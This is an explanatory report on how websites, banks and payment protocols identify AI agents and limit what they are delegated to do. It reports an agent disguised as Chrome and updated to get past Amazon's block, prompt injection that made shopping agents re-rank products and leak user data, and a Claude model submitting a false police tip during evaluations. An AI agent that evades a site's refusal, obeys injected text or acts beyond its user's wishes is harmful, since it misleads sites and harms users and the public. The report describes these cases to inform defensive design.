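The same study, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026), measured what happens to programs that give an AI agent's name without proof. Its measuring system, PARALLAX, started from the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026 and got usable results for 4,705 sites. It requested each page 18 times within a minute or two, using the same software and university network. Three requests used Chrome's name, and the other 15 used different identities in random order. A refusal counted only if all the Chrome requests used for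 comparison succeeded.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot, a crawler that collects training data | 27.8% |

Another 5% of sites sent the self-declared ChatGPT-User a different page from the one they sent Chrome, and 74% sent both the same page. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. As a control, the researchers sent one of the three Chrome requests at a random point among the others, and only 0.2% of sites refused it. When they retried the refused pages four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred.

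The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses the name Claude-User and comes from an address on Anthropic's published list, to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of them. Sites blocked it on 2%, and it declined to retrieve another 14%, for example because the site had asked such programs to stay away. If those shares held for every site that refused the imitation, the real fetcher would fail to get a page from about 4% of sites, compared with 17.7% for the imitation.

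Most of the refusals were therefore aimed at impostors. Google's crawler gets the same protection, which is why a false Googlebot was refused about as often as a false ChatGPT-User. The companies that sit between sites and visitors make many of these decisions. Sites behind Cloudflare or Akamai accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the sites behind Akamai, 32% refused even the unknown bot, compared with 0.9% of those behind Cloudflare, whose rules mostly target AI names.

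A site can list the programs it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, but these files were a poor guide to which agents' fetchers the site refused. In 88% of refusals, the site's robots.txt didn't exclude the fetcher.

### The incentive to pose as a browser

Programs that sites refuse under an AI name can often gain access by dropping it. On a smaller group of sites, 61% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the same program called itself Chrome, and 69% did on a home connection. Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring honestly has few drawbacks for companies with their own address ranges but serious ones for everyone else. They link this incentive to a 2025 report in which Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using undeclared crawlers to get round sites' restrictions.

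The conclusion is sound for operators with well-known names and no fixed addresses, but it is too strong for small operators. The program that called itself ChatGPT-User was not ChatGPT, so the sites that refused it were right to be suspicious. An honest new operator would use its own name, and the closest comparison is the unknown research bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. That is more than ten times the rate for Firefox, but well below a fifth of the web. The refusal rate might rise as the operator's name becomes familiar and sites add it to their rules.

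When an agent declares its name, a site can also show it different content from what other visitors see. One major news publisher served a page with a bank's sponsored text to every client that declared an AI name, but not to browsers or a client falsely claiming to be Googlebot. Such cases were rare, but a user who reads only the agent's answer would have no way to notice.

Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let any operator prove its name without owning addresses. That is plausible, given how well Anthropic's fetcher did, but they didn't test signatures. The fetcher also used different software from their imitation of it, so its address may not explain the whole difference, and the result comes from only one company. Refusals also varied with location. In the smaller group of sites, 16.0% refused ChatGPT-User from a home connection and 11.9% refused it from an Australian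 data centre. The measurements cover one week and leave out logins, shopping carts and checkouts, so they can't show how a bank would treat a signed agent that tries to change a payment.

### Recognising agents that don't declare themselves

A site can also look for signs that a visitor is software. Commercial services combine the name a visitor declares with the reputation of its network address, its behaviour over time and its fingerprint, meaning technical details of how it connects and displays pages.

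Chen and colleagues tested how much a visitor's software alone affects whether websites refuse it. Among 1,028 sites that served a full copy of Chrome, 10.4% refused a simpler program that identified itself as Chrome, and 12.9% refused a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. Sites that accepted these programs may have failed to recognise them, or recognised them and let them in anyway. A program also controlled the full copy of Chrome, and the count excluded sites that refused it, so the results don't show how often sites can recognise an agent using a full browser.

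Amazon's experience suggests that a website can recognize an agent posing as an ordinary browser, but not for long. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Amazon detected the assistant in its store in August 2025 even though Comet identified itself as Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past the block.

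Even if a bank could reliably recognize agents, it still wouldn't know whether one belonged to Maria or to a thief with her password. Blocking every suspected agent would also lock out some customers with unusual browsers.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves, as its conditions of use already require, and to respect a store's decision to refuse them. Kaba argued that Amazon can't manage security risks from an agent it can't see, and cited reports that prompt injection and phishing worked against Comet. He also complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that Amazon had to keep paying staff to trace it. He said that after an earlier product placed customers' orders through accounts Perplexity controlled, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached a deal.

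Perplexity answered in a public post, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. In the text as reposted by Sneos (2025), Perplexity says such assistants differ from crawlers and bots because they act only at the user's request, and it accuses Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising sales.

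Having a user's authority doesn't exempt an agent from identifying itself. Someone with power of attorney can act for a client at a bank but still has to show their own identification. Perplexity's practical worry is better founded, since a site that can recognise an agent can also refuse it, as many did in October. The underlying disagreement between Amazon and Perplexity is about who should decide whether a customer may use an agent. Signatures can't settle that, but signed requests would make Amazon's refusals easier to enforce.

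The design of Comet's assistant complicated the legal question of who was visiting the store. According to the appeals court's opinion, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Educated Guesswork points out that an agent that shares none of its user's passwords or cookies is just another visitor. Comet's assistant, however, works in the user's browser.

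Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a similar California law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers. In March 2026 it won an order barring Perplexity's assistant from its store, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*). Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It also argued that Amazon's interpretation would let internet platforms use criminal law to block competing technology their own users had chosen, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026).

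On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant was a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how this law applies to AI agents.

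The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before them. They didn't decide whether an agent must identify itself, and in a footnote they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, pointed out that this could shift the legal risk to users, who might unknowingly break a contract if every site can set its own rules for agents. But he also asked why the law shouldn't support a site that has clearly said it doesn't want agents. He expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's maker does during each visit, since too much involvement could make the maker responsible instead of the user.

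Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Meta's new AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Muse's users saw a message citing the conditions of use they had accepted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

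The Perplexity case has returned to the trial court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. No ruling on that complaint had been reported by early December 2026.

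## Passing limited authority to an agent and onward

Maria's signed grant lets her own agent change the rent payment. But suppose the bank accepts such changes only by phone, so her agent hires another company's voice agent to make the call. The bank then gets a call from software that Maria never approved and that isn't named in her grant. The voice agent needs to prove that it may act for Maria, and the bank needs to know that the voice agent's permission is no broader than the one she gave her own agent.

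### Impersonation and delegation

Maria's agent could lend the voice agent its own credentials. This would be the quickest solution, but it is impersonation and has the same drawbacks as letting an agent log in with Maria's password. With delegation, the voice agent has its own identity and presents a separate grant that links it to Maria.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) makes it a basic requirement that agents never impersonate their users and that the receiving system check both the agent's identity and its inherited authority each time the agent acts. A grant of authority can also carry conditions, such as expiring in ten seconds or working only on secure hardware.

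### A chain of three grants

Suppose the voice agent finds that the bank also requires an online form, and delegates it to a third agent. Each grant names the public key of the agent that receives it, and that agent signs any further grant with the matching private key. All three grants allow only a change to payment 14 that keeps the same payee.

| Grant | From | To | Highest rent | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
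| 1 | Maria | Her agent | $1,000 | 31 January |
| 2 | Her agent | Voice agent | $980 | 20 January |
| 3 | Voice agent | Form-filling agent | $980 | 15 January |

On 14 January the form-filling agent asks for $980 and sends the bank all three grants. The bank then makes these checks:

1. It checks Maria's signature on grant 1, using the public key it has on record for her.
2. It finds her agent's key in grant 1 and uses it to check grant 2, then finds the voice agent's key in grant 2 and uses it to check grant 3.
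3. It asks the form-filling agent to sign a fresh random number, which proves that the agent holds the key named in grant 3.
4. It compares the request with the limits in every grant. The lowest amount is $980 and the earliest end date is 15 January, so the request passes.

If the voice agent had written $1,200 and 28 February into grant 3, its signature would still be valid. But the bank also applies the first two grants, so the limit would stay at $980 and the permission would end on 20 January. A stricter bank could reject the whole chain. The voice agent can't avoid grant 2 by leaving it out, because only grant 2 names the voice agent's key.

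Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total, however. If Maria gives her agent $1,000 to furnish a room, it could hire two shopping agents and allow each $600. Both grants are narrower than hers, but together the agents could spend $1,200. The shops can't prevent this by checking the chain, because each shop sees only its own sale. Somebody who sees all the purchases, such as Maria's card company, has to keep a running total.

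### Identity for running programs

Every agent in the chain needs an identity of its own. Engineers call a running program a workload, and large companies already issue credentials to theirs automatically. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose treating agents in the same way and using OAuth for their permissions. They work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and they want to combine existing standards instead of writing a new protocol. For the voice agent, it would work roughly like this:

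1. The operator starts the agent on one of its servers.
2. A provisioning service examines evidence about the program, such as where it is running and whether anyone has altered its software.
3. If the evidence is good enough, the service issues a credential that ties a key to the agent's identifier, such as `spiffe://voice.example/caller`.
4. The agent proves that it holds the key whenever it contacts another service. It gets a new credential before the old one expires.
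5. If the agent is acting for Maria, it also needs permission that she has delegated, which an OAuth token can carry.

The language model must never have access to the credentials. The program around the model holds them and signs its requests, so a letter containing malicious instructions can't make the model reveal a key. The letter could still make the model request the wrong payment, which the program would then sign.

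The identity part is already in use. SPIFFE, the system behind the identifier in step 3, has users including Uber, Stripe and Netflix, according to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026). Otsuka and colleagues rate workload identity as the most mature way to authenticate agents, but it doesn't cover what an agent may do. Kasselman and colleagues' proposal to join workload identity to OAuth is still a draft. According to its status page, an IETF working group has adopted it and replaced the July 2026 version with the group's own draft.

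Kasselman and colleagues also don't cover how to turn a plain-language task into a list of permissions, so Maria would still need the kind of translation South and colleagues proposed.

OAuth is awkward for long chains of delegation. An agent can exchange one token for another that suits the next service, but an authorization server has to issue each of them. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding agent that passes a developer's task to a ticketing agent. This handoff would require several nested tokens with fixed contents. An exchanged token can include an "actor" field, which Otsuka and colleagues list among the ways to trace authority back to a person, so Prakash goes too far in objecting that such a token has no record of the original chain. He also objects, more convincingly, that an agent can't narrow an OAuth token's authority without going back to the server, and that a server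 at one company may have no arrangement with a server at another.

### Tokens that agents can narrow themselves

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets one agent hand a task to another without involving a server. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block of a token. This block sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the number of handovers allowed (three by default). Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the limits and gives a reason for the handover. The last agent can add a block with the cost and a digest of the result.

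In one of Prakash's examples, an orchestrating agent starts with $5 and access to every tool. It gives a research agent 50 cents and permission to search and browse. The research agent gives a temporary helper 10 cents and permission only to search, and the helper reports spending 3 cents. Anyone with the public keys can check this history, but the helper's report of its own spending is unproven unless someone else verifies it.

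Prakash tried six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds: using a tool outside the grant, presenting an expired token, signing with the wrong key and altering the token. They missed excessive handovers and handovers with no stated reason because they have no rules against either. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little, since the rules are fixed. The tests show that the code enforces AIP's rules, but not how well the protocol would resist an attacker looking for a new weakness.

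In a test with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of the total of about 2.75 seconds, and the language model took nearly all the rest. Companies therefore have little reason to reject signed chains over speed. Each handover also adds only 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

AIP's verifier doesn't track what an agent has already spent, so the helper with a ten-cent limit could make 20 purchases of ten cents each. Prakash leaves the running total to the system that runs the agents. He also prefers tokens that last less than an hour to a system for revoking them. A thief who copies a token can replay it until it expires.

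A one-hour token expires too soon for an errand that may take until 31 January. Maria could sign a new one every hour, which is impractical, or let a service renew it for her. The service could stop renewing when she cancels, but she would again depend on a server, which AIP was meant to avoid. AIP is still a research prototype, with open-source code in Python and Rust.

### One purchase through AP2

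Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 calls a signed grant a mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. Each has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which approves a specific purchase.

If Maria is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise she approves open ones, and the agent later signs the closed ones. Suppose she wants a desk that is out of stock, and tells her agent to buy it for at most $150 if it returns before 31 January. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

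1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for the desk and an open Payment Mandate with the $150 limit.
2. A trusted screen shows Maria the limits, and she approves them with her fingerprint. The screen's software, which must not be a language model, signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. Maria goes back to work. On 12 January the desk is in stock for $139. The agent puts it in a cart, and the shop signs a description of the cart.
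4. The agent writes and signs closed mandates for this purchase. Both contain the digest of the shop's signed cart.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandates to the company that holds Maria's card details. That company checks the signatures and the limit, and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the cart is the one it signed and that the desk fits Maria's instructions, then asks its payment processor for the money.
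7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The shared digest prevents anyone from moving Maria's payment approval to a different cart, such as one with a $139 gift card. The agent must also show each company only the limits it needs for its checks, so the shop may never learn that Maria would have paid $150. If she later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what she approved and what the shop offered.

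AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also lets the company that provides the agent sign for the user, if the verifier lists that company as a trusted provider. Maria then doesn't have to manage a key, but the verifier's only evidence that she agreed is the provider's statement. The specification does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, as when Maria's agent hires a second agent to buy a desk.

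### The card networks' schemes

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online comparison of payment protocols, Visa's protocol uses Web Bot Auth and signed web requests to show a shop that an agent is genuine, while AP2 also covers what the user authorized. A shop could use Visa's signature to recognise the agent and an AP2 mandate to check Maria's limits.

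Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, is closer to AP2. Mastercard developed the scheme with Google, which describes it as a tamper-proof log of the actions users authorize. Both companies have contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning the designs into specifications.

These schemes are at different stages. Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. AP2 has a published specification and sample code, but Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own. AP2 is also optional for shops. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that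 AP2 is designed to work with, activates mandates only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

If several schemes are in use, shops could have to run different checks for each. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International were trying to make their protocols work together, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on its own framework. It would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorized, information they don't routinely share today, according to *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026).

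### Using a mandate twice or in the wrong place

Agents often retry when they get no answer. If the shop received the first request but its reply was lost, resending the same mandate could charge Maria twice. A thief could also copy a mandate from a debugging log and use it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied these problems at eBay when AP2 was at version 0.1. They found that AP2 required signatures and expiry dates, but didn't require verifiers to refuse a repeated mandate. AP2 also left each company to ensure that a mandate meant for one shop couldn't pay another through a shared payment processor.

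Their remedy is a gateway that every request must pass through before it reaches the shop. It makes three checks:

1. The signature is valid and the mandate is recent.
2. A digest of the task, the agent, the shop and the permitted action matches the digest signed in the mandate.
3. Nobody has used the mandate's nonce before. The gateway looks up the nonce and records it in one indivisible step, so if two copies arrive together, only one can succeed.

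In a simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the full gateway stopped all of them. The gateway needed both the nonce and the digest. With the nonce alone, a thief could still take an unused mandate to another shop, because its first use there looked new. The digest alone didn't stop a mandate from being reused at the intended shop.

The perfect score mostly follows from the design, since a gateway that stores every nonce will reject every repeat as long as its records are consistent. The practical question is how much time and memory this takes. In a ten-second test at 10,000 requests a second, checking a request took about 3.8 milliseconds, and the list of nonces for all 100,000 requests needed about 12 megabytes. Lan and colleagues suggest keeping nonces for 60 seconds, which at the same rate means 600,000 nonces and about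 72 megabytes, still a small amount for a server.

Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay, and its shared digest ties a payment to one cart. It also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. But AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so relying on the agent to follow that rule would be unwise. Aviv and colleagues list single use among the things verifiers must enforce. If Maria wants her agent to buy coffee every week, the payment company also has to check that the purchases together stay within her budget.

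### Cancelling one link

Revoking a grant becomes more complicated when agents share helpers. Suppose Maria's rent agent and calendar agent have both given the same voice agent permission to ask the bank for her payment dates. The voice agent has passed that permission to a translation agent at another company. The rent agent then withdraws its grant.

One simple method is to cancel that grant and every grant below it. This would stop the voice agent and the translation agent, even though the calendar agent's grant still authorizes both. Another method is for each company to cancel only the grants in its own system. If the calendar agent had never given permission, the voice and translation agents should both lose theirs, but a company whose system doesn't cover the translation agent would leave that agent running.

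Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. An agent loses its permission only if every chain of grants from Maria to that agent includes the cancelled one. To apply the rule, a program lists all the agents it can reach from Maria by following the grants, removes the cancelled grant and makes the list again. The agents missing from the second list have lost their permission:

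```
agents that lose permission =
    reach(all grants) − reach(all grants except the cancelled one)
```

In the example, both helpers stay on the second list because the calendar agent's grant still leads to them. If the rent agent and the calendar agent withdraw at the same time, the program must remove both grants before it makes the second list. If it handles them separately, the other grant will still lead to the helpers each time, so the program will cancel nothing.

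Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 25 combinations of agent workflows and inputs, running each one 20 times. Agents shared helpers in 13 of the 25. In 320 cases across the runs, cancelling everything below a withdrawn grant would have cut off a shared helper that still had another valid grant. VERA preserved the helper's permission in all 320. Because the researchers chose the workflows and repeated each one, these cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

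The rule also assumes that any one grant is enough. If a payment needed approval from both Maria and her husband, either of them should be able to stop it, and VERA would need a different rule. VERA also doesn't ensure that everyone learns of a cancellation. A bank that hasn't received the notice will use an old list of grants and get the wrong answer, much as browsers accepted revoked certificates when they couldn't reach the certificate authority.

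### Checking at the moment of action

Permission can also end between approval and action. Suppose the bank approves Maria's change on the afternoon of 11 January and queues it for the following night. On the 12th she calls off the errand. If the overnight software processes everything in the queue without checking that it is still approved, the rent payment goes up anyway.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses this with a version number for the agent's current authority. In its example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. Market conditions then change and the system cuts the agent's trading limit, which raises the version to 42. The last program before the trade detects the old number and rejects the order, which then needs a new approval. The number changes even if nobody has edited a rule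 or revoked a credential. Shajari tested the idea only with a simulated broker. The bank could do something similar by raising the number whenever Maria changes or cancels a grant.

Blackburn and colleagues would go further and issue a separate credential for each payment. An agent's ordinary login would let it look things up and propose payments, but not make them. Once the system has checked a proposal, it issues a short-lived credential containing a digest of the exact payment, including the payee, amount and account, so an attempt to change $980 to $1,980 fails. The payment system uses up the credential as it sends the money, so a second attempt also fails. For small, routine payments, the system could rely on a recent copy of the agent's status, but for riskier ones it would have to check the current status.

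Single-use credentials would also limit the damage from a long chain. If the bank issued a credential for the $980 change only to the form-filling agent, the voice agent would never hold anything that could move money. Each action would require an extra exchange with the bank, which is reasonable for a rent payment but slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes a minute.

### When a valid grant leads to the wrong act

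An authentic agent with a current grant can still do something its principal never wanted. Prakash doesn't claim that AIP protects against harmful acts that an agent's permissions allow, and Lan and colleagues concede that their gateway can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

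If the tip had been signed and the police had checked the signature, they would have known immediately that it came from Anthropic's software and could have asked the company about it in July. But the tip would still have been false, even with a valid signature. Requiring a grant wouldn't have helped much either, because tip lines are meant to take information from strangers. Preventing the tip was up to Anthropic, which could have blocked the model from submitting forms on live sites. The company has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

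The same distinction applies to payments. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2, rated eight as high risk in at least one kind of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system. The agent reads product listings, messages and search results before it writes a mandate, and AP2's signatures don't protect that material, so an attacker often doesn't need to forge a mandate. If a dishonest seller describes a doll's-house desk as Maria's desk, her agent may put it in the cart and sign valid mandates for it.

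*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested prompt injection on AP2 and reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary by Aviv and colleagues, hostile text could change how a shopping agent ranked products and make it leak the user's data, even though the mandates were signed.

### Checking the action itself

Some defences ignore how convincing the agent's credentials are and examine what it is about to do. Zhou and Zhang survey several kinds, which would catch different mistakes in Maria's errand:

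- **Check the details of the request.** Progent compares each call to a tool with a set of rules and asks for approval before it widens them. It could block a payment above $1,000 before the request left the agent's system.
- **Check where the details came from.** ToolFence traces the source of sensitive values. A rule could allow the new rent to come from the landlord's letter but require the payee's account number to come from Maria's saved payees. A forged letter with a new account number would then fail.
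- **Check the target.** ZTAC works out exactly which item an operation will affect, then confirms that the operation reaches that item. This could catch an agent that has permission to change payment 14 but is about to change payment 41.
- **Let another program act.** With SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only that operation.

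Each method depends on software that can identify what an action does. A program that receives only the screen position of a click can't determine whether the button changes the rent or closes the account. It also can't stop an action that bypasses it, such as one taken through a second tool that nobody monitors. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to measure which unauthorized actions remain possible, as well as whether the agent took any.

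Checks inside the agent's system and checks at the bank protect against different failures. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) points out that tools such as Progent limit what an agent decides or which tools it calls, but not what a signed payment credential permits once it has left the agent. The bank can enforce Maria's limits but usually can't see the letter her agent read.

Neither side can settle a question that Maria's instructions don't answer. If the shop no longer sells her desk but has a similar one for $145, the price may be acceptable and the agent's signature valid. AP2 sensibly lets the shop return an error when it can't tell whether the purchase fits her instructions, and the agent then has to bring Maria back to approve the cart herself.

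## Who should vouch for agents

Maria's bank knows her, so it can check her grant itself. It doesn't know the company that runs her agent, so it must either investigate every such operator or rely on somebody else's judgement. Engineers, companies and researchers have proposed at least five ways to supply that judgement. Few of the proposals cover cost, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each system would work.

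| Who vouches | Who checks the operator | Who can expel it | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed phone companies | The company that assigns its number, plus vetting firms | A regulator, or the body that lets companies sign | The operator, through phone bills and vetting fees |
| The operator, with its own published key | Nobody, beyond its control of a web domain | Each site, for itself only | The operator for the domain, each site for tracking behaviour |
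| A platform or payment network | The platform or network | The platform or network, everywhere at once | Shops and operators, through fees |
| Issuers of credentials that the user holds | Often nobody, since issuers mainly check the user | Each verifier, for itself only | Users, or a government that funds the wallets |
| An employer | Its own IT department | The employer | The employer |

### Licensed phone companies

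Wendt (2026) argued for licensing in *Lessons Learned from Certificate Governance for Telephone Numbers*, presented at a March workshop of the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. He said phone fraud used to need many people to make the calls, but AI agents are removing that limit. In his view, a certificate helps only if somebody can hold its owner to account: "If no one can revoke it, it is just a token." The phone system's chain of approvals ends with licensed phone companies, and a regulator can take away a bad company's licence.

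Wendt wants agents to have a similar chain that ends with an accountable person or corporation. He wants an agent's credentials to show which country's law applies, and a separate authorization to show what the agent may do. He also lists public logs among the lessons of the phone system, although STIR/SHAKEN doesn't have any.

Wendt is a vice president at Somos, which administers North America's phone numbering plan and sells caller authentication services, so a system built on number registries would bring it business. His point about revocation is sound, but the power to expel does little good if nobody uses it. The body that governs call signing in the United States had never permanently revoked a phone company's token on its own initiative over false attestations, while browser makers expelled several certificate authorities without any licensing law.

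*VESPER*, a draft standard by Wendt and Sliwa (2025), would move the signature from the phone company to the caller. If the operator of Maria's agent rented a number, it would work like this:

1. The phone company that assigns the number registers the link between number and operator with a "notary agent", under an identifier that doesn't reveal the operator's name. The operator gets a token that proves its right to use the number.
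2. If the operator wants to display other details, such as its name or the purpose of its calls, a vetting firm checks them and issues a second token.
3. The operator shows both tokens to a CA, which issues a certificate limited to that number and those details.
4. The certificate goes into a public log, which returns a receipt.
5. The operator signs its calls with the certificate's key. The bank's phone company checks the signature, the number, the details and the receipt.

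The log can contain the details themselves or only their digests. If it shows names in full, the bank can notice when someone else registers a caller under the bank's name. Digests protect private details but would hide such an impostor, so Wendt and Sliwa suggest logging business names in full and sensitive information as digests.

VESPER doesn't define how to vet a company or settle a dispute over a name. Both were weak points of EV certificates, and the Kentucky company called Stripe, Inc could presumably pass vetting under VESPER too. In the July 2025 version, the security section was still a placeholder.

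Licensing could also exclude small developers. If vetting cost each operator $500, a student with ten users would pay $50 per user, while a company with a million users would pay a twentieth of a cent per user. Supporters can reply that only the phone company needs a licence, and the student is its customer. But if the FCC adopts its proposed fines for improper attestations, a phone company may turn away a student with an AI caller rather than risk a fine.

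National law is another limit. Wendt acknowledges that cross-border call signing still works only between the United States and Canada. An ITU study group is working on centrally governed trust anchors that would let other countries recognise each other's signatures. Wendt likes phone numbers as a model because the country code shows which authority governs the number. But the code doesn't show where the caller is, because a criminal abroad can rent an American number. American regulators could then pursue the company that rented out the number, but probably not the criminal.

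An international company register could at least show who the operator is. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, among the organisations working on trust for agents. Its codes would distinguish the two Stripes even where their names match. But GLEIF is not a regulator, so it can't stop a listed company from running a dishonest agent.

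### Keys that operators publish themselves

Under Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes its key on its own website, and each site decides whether to trust it. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, made a similar proposal to NIST for an Agent Name Service that ties agents' names to domains, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A student with ten users could join such a system in an afternoon for the price of a domain, and no rival or regulator could keep her out.

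The weakness is that each site must discover bad operators on its own. Suppose a dishonest operator can cheat each bank once before that bank blocks it. If 1,000 banks don't share information, it can cheat 1,000 times. If they share a blocklist, it may cheat only a few before the rest block it. But whoever runs the list then becomes a gatekeeper and needs a way to correct mistakes.

A site can depend less on reputation by limiting what any visitor can do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends three checks on every consequential request. The service verifies the operator's signature, checks that the person's permission covers the exact action, and applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. It then sends the customer a receipt and a way to challenge or undo the action.

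Loosemore's rule for the first check is "No signature, no entry", but he also expects some agents to work inside the customer's own browser, where the service can't tell them from the customer. The caps and confirmations protect the service in those cases. They also slow down customers who do everything themselves, so a bank would probably use them only for risky changes.

Asking for a signature only on consequential requests would also preserve some anonymous access. Someone whose agent looks up a clinic's opening hours, or reads about an illness, has good reason to stay anonymous, and the clinic loses little by answering. If sites demanded signatures even for reading, they would learn much more about agents than they now learn about the people who visit them.

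### Platforms and payment networks

A shop that accepts cards relies on the card network and the banks instead of investigating every cardholder itself. Visa and Mastercard are extending this arrangement to agents. The network can set one standard for everybody, and an operator that cheats one shop can lose access to all of them. For a small shop with no security staff, this may be the only realistic option.

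Critics worry about the same power. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, Saavedra Martinez (2026) argues that shared logins have already made people dependent on a few identity providers, which he describes as close to monopolies of trust. He notes that in China, WeChat and Alipay combine identity, payments and access control in line with government rules. Verification there is convenient because one company controls so much of it, but a person or developer that such a company rejects may have no other provider to use.

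A platform may also compete with the operators it judges. For instance, Google makes agents and wrote AP2, and Amazon has refused other companies' shopping agents.

Supporters can answer that there are several networks, and that Visa, Mastercard and Google are handing their designs to standards bodies or making them work together. That helps developers build for all of them. But a shared format doesn't determine which operators are admitted, so an excluded operator would still need published admission rules and a way to appeal. Payment networks are also little help to a clinic when an agent wants to book an appointment and nobody is paying yet.

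### Credentials that the user holds

Maria could instead keep verifiable credentials from a government office or bank in a digital wallet, an app that she or her agent controls. Kalyanasundaram notes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that EU law requires every member state to offer citizens such a wallet. SpruceID, which sells wallet technology, has urged NIST to consider such credentials for agents' permissions.

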